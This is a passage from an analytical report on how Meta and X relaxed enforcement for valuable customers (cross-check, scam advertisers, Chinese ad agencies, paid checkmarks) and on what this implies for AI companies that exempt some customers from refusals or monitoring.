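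Meta had claimed that cross-check was designed to protect human rights, but the Board concluded that it "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns". Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but journalists and campaign groups had no obvious way to get onto the list. Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its usual ones, which it would surely have wanted to know if it ran the programme mainly to prevent mistakes.

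These findings rest on internal documents and on what Meta told the Board. They show that Meta treated listed users differently and considered commercial value when choosing whom to list, so cross-check fails the second test of refusal integrity. Nobody has measured how much harm the extra views caused.

Meta had made one useful change in late 2021, when it began choosing some posts for a second review based on their content, regardless of who wrote them. The Board made 32 recommendations for going further. It wanted Meta to hide the most serious posts during review, to give journalists and similar users a separate queue from business partners, and to stop protecting commercial users who kept breaking the rules. It also wanted Meta to publicly mark some protected accounts, including those of politicians and business partners.

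Meta later announced changes that it said would make the system "more effective, accountable and equitable". In April 2024, it gave the part of the system based on lists of users a new name, Secondary Sensitive Entity Review, according to Meta's page on the case. But documents from 2024 and 2025 describe a similar protection for some of Meta's advertisers.

### Suspected scammers who kept advertising

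The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Reuters' 2025 investigation of Meta's advertising business, which drew on four years of internal documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion, or 10.1% of that year's revenue. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud every day.

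Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Suppose the software correctly rates 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be frauds. Meta would let 90 frauds continue in order to spare 10 honest businesses. A 95% threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much damage as leaving 19 frauds in business. This seems very unlikely, because the honest advertiser can appeal or advertise elsewhere, while each fraud may rob many people.

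Meta had a milder measure for advertisers below the threshold. Advertisers on its platforms bid against each other for space, and Meta made those it suspected of fraud pay more to win, a policy it called "penalty bids". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the aim was to make them less competitive, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

If Stone's account is right, the policy helped and Meta lost some revenue as a result. But Meta also collected more from each suspicious advertisement that still ran. For example, if a 50% surcharge halves the number of advertisements, Meta keeps 75% of the revenue. The surcharge is also least effective against the most profitable fraudsters, who can best afford it.

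#### More strikes for bigger spenders

Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some larger advertisers, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. These figures come from different documents and may not count the same offences. A large advertiser will also collect more strikes because it runs more advertisements. For example, 8 strikes would be 8% of the advertisements if a small business ran 100, and 500 strikes would be 5% if a large one ran 10,000.

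Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the company's advertisements broke Meta's rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company but hasn't said when.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Revenue lost from blocking legitimate advertisements by mistake counted towards the limit.

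Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support him, since the company planned to cut prohibited advertisements' share of its revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much bigger change than 0.15%. But Meta may have expected to recover most of the lost revenue. When it removes an advertisement, the space goes to the next bidder, so Meta loses only the difference between the two bids.

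The expected fines were too small to change this calculation. Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In terms of the seller's decision described earlier, Meta expected to bear only a small share, *s*, of the harm. According to one document, its leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was the company's policy.

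#### The Chinese agencies

Chinese companies spent over $18 billion on Meta's advertising in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of that went to ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause after what one document called "follow-up from Zuck", referring to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

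Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. The rise and fall are fairly good evidence that the team's work was effective, but this was not a controlled experiment, because Meta changed other rules at about the same time. For instance, it let new Chinese agencies back onto its platforms to "unlock" revenue, and found that half the revenue they brought in came from advertisements that broke its safety rules. It barred new Chinese agencies again in late 2024.

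This comes close to failing the fourth test. No agency seems to have threatened to leave, but Meta could see how much money it was turning away.

Meta sold most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, and it gave them much the same protection that cross-check gave to celebrities. If Meta's software flagged an agency's advertisement, the advertisement kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025, staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited advertisements in a month. More than 75% of that spending came from protected accounts.

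One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them. A colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total. Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Horwitz also tested the system himself by telling three smaller agencies that he wanted to run banned advertisements. Each set up an account for $30 or less, plus a slightly higher commission than usual. His advertisements, which asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 users. When he tried without an agency, Meta's software immediately shut down the flagged advertisements. This suggests that anyone could buy the agencies' protection, though it was one reporter's test and not a controlled study.

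#### Why Meta didn't verify everyone

Meta could have checked the identity of every advertiser, as Google had largely done. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. It also sold businesses a badge that combined verification with better customer support for up to $349.99 a month, and staff worried that universal checks would undercut it. Economists' work on versioning predicts this problem.

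Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta calculated that the fines would exceed all its profits there and rushed to comply. Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it, which is the closest thing to a causal estimate in the documents.

The Taiwanese government reported larger falls, including 96% for investment scams, but it had introduced other measures, such as its own software to scan Meta's advertisements. Some of the harm also moved to other countries, where Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements more often.

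#### Meta's reply and the legal response

Stone called the documents "a selective view" of Meta's approach to fraud. He said the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

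A fall in reports is encouraging, but people may also stop reporting when the platform doesn't act. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers who had messaged users.

After the first article appeared, two US senators asked the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In December 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud and profited from it. Meta strongly denies this, and the allegations carry less weight than the internal figures they draw on. The European Commission also asked Meta for information about scam advertisements, and Taiwan fined the company about $590,000 over the year for four violations.

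### X's blue checkmarks

Until November 2022, a blue checkmark on Twitter meant that the company had confirmed who ran a prominent account. Elon Musk, who had just bought the site, dismissed this as a "lords & peasants system" and began selling the mark for $8 a month. His complaint had some merit, since the old rules excluded anyone who wasn't well known. Twitter's employees had warned before the launch that people would abuse paid checkmarks, and a wave of impersonators followed. The company relaunched the product in December with more safeguards.

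Under X's rules, a subscriber needs a confirmed phone number and an account with no signs of deception, and X's staff review each application. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) uses the number of reviewers to estimate that they spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on each account. Showing an identity document was optional. X also ranked subscribers' replies higher, and more expensive subscriptions gave a bigger boost.

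#### Who bought them

*Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verification status of 2.85 million accounts just before the change and about two months later. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies, expressed conservative views or praised Musk were more likely than others to gain a checkmark. These correlations can't show that the checkmark helped anyone commit fraud, and many people promote cryptocurrencies honestly.

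The same researchers surveyed 299 Americans and found that more than half wrongly thought the blue checkmark still required proof of identity, which gives dishonest buyers a reason to want one. But *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) cites 2019 experiments suggesting that a checkmark no longer made an account more credible. People may therefore misunderstand what the mark means without trusting its owner much more. The boost to replies could matter more than the mark itself, because it affects even readers who ignore checkmarks.

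X told the European Commission that it had changed the policy to reduce fake accounts. A former Twitter employee agreed that a fee could deter some kinds of spam, but told the Commission that it would not stop "cost-insensitive actors", such as governments trying to influence an election.

The proceeds of fraud can also easily cover the fee. A thousand checkmarks would cost $8,000 a month. One Canadian lost about $28,000 to a cryptocurrency scam run from a hacked Facebook account, enough to pay for those checkmarks for more than three months.

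BEUC, a European consumer group, alleged in July 2026 that scammers were still buying cheap X subscriptions to gain reach and credibility. It quoted a price of $3 a month, although the cheapest subscription did not include a checkmark when the Commission examined X. BEUC's examples are worrying, but they don't show how common such scams are among subscribers.

#### The European decision

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in the first such decision under the Digital Services Act, according to Associated Press' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). The fine covered X's checkmark, its poor public database of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission found that X had kept the look of the old checkmark but removed most of the checks behind it, and that X profited from the confusion because the old meaning helped sell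 subscriptions.

X replied that publicity had made the mark's new meaning well known, that no verification system is perfect and that the law didn't require it to verify anyone. It also criticised the survey as small, American and conducted too early. The Commission answered that the publicity was mostly in English and had faded, while X had more than 100 million users in the EU. In its own risk assessment, X had admitted that some people might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities. This is the most damaging evidence because it shows that X knew about the problem and kept selling the mark.

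The Commission's decision is a legal finding that the design was misleading. The Commission didn't test users itself or measure how much money they lost, arguing that the case was clear enough without this. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that much of the evidence was reproducible, so outside researchers could in principle have reached the same conclusions. X had made that harder by rejecting, up to May 2024, 95.8% of researchers' applications for data.

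X submitted a remedy for the checkmark in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *'Spoiler: it’s business as usual'* reports that X now calls users with the checkmark "premium" instead of "verified" in Europe, but told them that "it's business as usual". In July, the Commission accepted X's separate plan for the database and researchers' access, although a board of national regulators had found it insufficient (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)).

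X and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*). In September, the US government asked to join the case on their side, objecting mainly to the Commission's reach over American companies and to its decision to hold Musk personally liable (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*). The Commission said the next day that it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If X wins on those grounds, the court may never decide whether the checkmark misled people.

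### How AI companies' revenue differs

Social media platforms earn most of their money from advertisers who want to reach an audience, while AI companies mostly charge the person or business that uses the model. The table compares what valued customers received and who was likely to suffer.

| Case | Main source of revenue | What the valued customer gets | Who is most likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
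| Cross-check | Advertisements shown to the audience | More time before Meta removes a post | People who see the post or are its target |
| Meta's suspected scammers | The suspected scammers themselves | Higher prices or more strikes instead of a ban | People who see the advertisements |
| X's checkmarks | Subscriptions | A mark of trust and more prominent replies | People who trust the account |
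| AI exemptions | Subscriptions and usage fees | Fewer refusals or less monitoring | Outsiders, such as the owner of a hacked server |

The people harmed on a platform are often its users, and their complaints can hurt its business. In 2022, Meta told staff to focus on scammers who posed as celebrities or well-known brands, partly because such scams upset advertisers. Formal models of moderation predict such selective protection. An AI company faces even less of this pressure, since most victims of misuse aren't its customers.

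AI companies probably have much less money at stake when they ban someone for misuse. Suppose 1 in 1,000 customers misuses a model and spends as much as the average customer. Banning all of them would cost 0.1% of revenue, which is within even Meta's 0.15% limit. If the company also bans 20 honest customers for every misuser, the cost rises to 2.1%. The commercial pressure therefore comes mostly from honest customers who dislike being blocked or watched, as it did when Anthropic exempted some businesses from its data retention rule.

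An AI company could still enforce its rules less strictly for large accounts, as Meta did. Anthropic and OpenAI publish what applicants need for their security programmes, which is a clear improvement on cross-check's secret lists. They could also publish how many serious warnings lead to a suspension, with separate figures for large and small accounts. Meta's strike limits and its cap on lost revenue became public only through a leak.

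#### Resellers and delayed reviews

Meta's Chinese agencies resemble AI companies' customers more closely than its celebrities do. Meta trusted 11 companies, which shared their accounts with smaller ones, and Meta lost track of who was buying. OpenAI's approved security partners could pose a similar problem. A researcher could repeat Horwitz's test by asking these partners for work that the rules forbid and recording how many agree. The requests would have to target a system set up for the test, so that nobody got hurt if a partner agreed.

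The delay in cross-check would be more dangerous in an AI system. Meta can still remove a post after five days, but an AI company can't take back an exploit once a customer has it. If a classifier flags an exempt customer's request as unusually dangerous, it would be safer to hold the answer until someone has reviewed it. The review would have to be fast, because a hospital under cyberattack can't wait five days. An AI company that promised such reviews without hiring enough people would soon have a backlog like Meta's, and would have to choose between annoying its best customers with delays and letting their requests through unreviewed.

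#### Regulation in one country

Taiwan's experience suggests that large fines can make a company check its customers when bad publicity doesn't, and that one country's rules may push the harm to other countries. This would be a bigger problem with AI misuse, since an attacker who can't get an account in a strict country may get one in a lenient country and attack the same targets.

The EU is harder to avoid because of its size. In August 2026, it added ChatGPT to the list of very large services that the Commission supervises under the Digital Services Act, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). ChatGPT is listed as a search engine, and the rule X broke concerns online platforms, so the checkmark decision may not apply directly to ChatGPT. But the Commission can now demand information about ChatGPT from OpenAI under the same law, and could ask whether OpenAI treats the service's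 most valuable customers differently when they break the rules.
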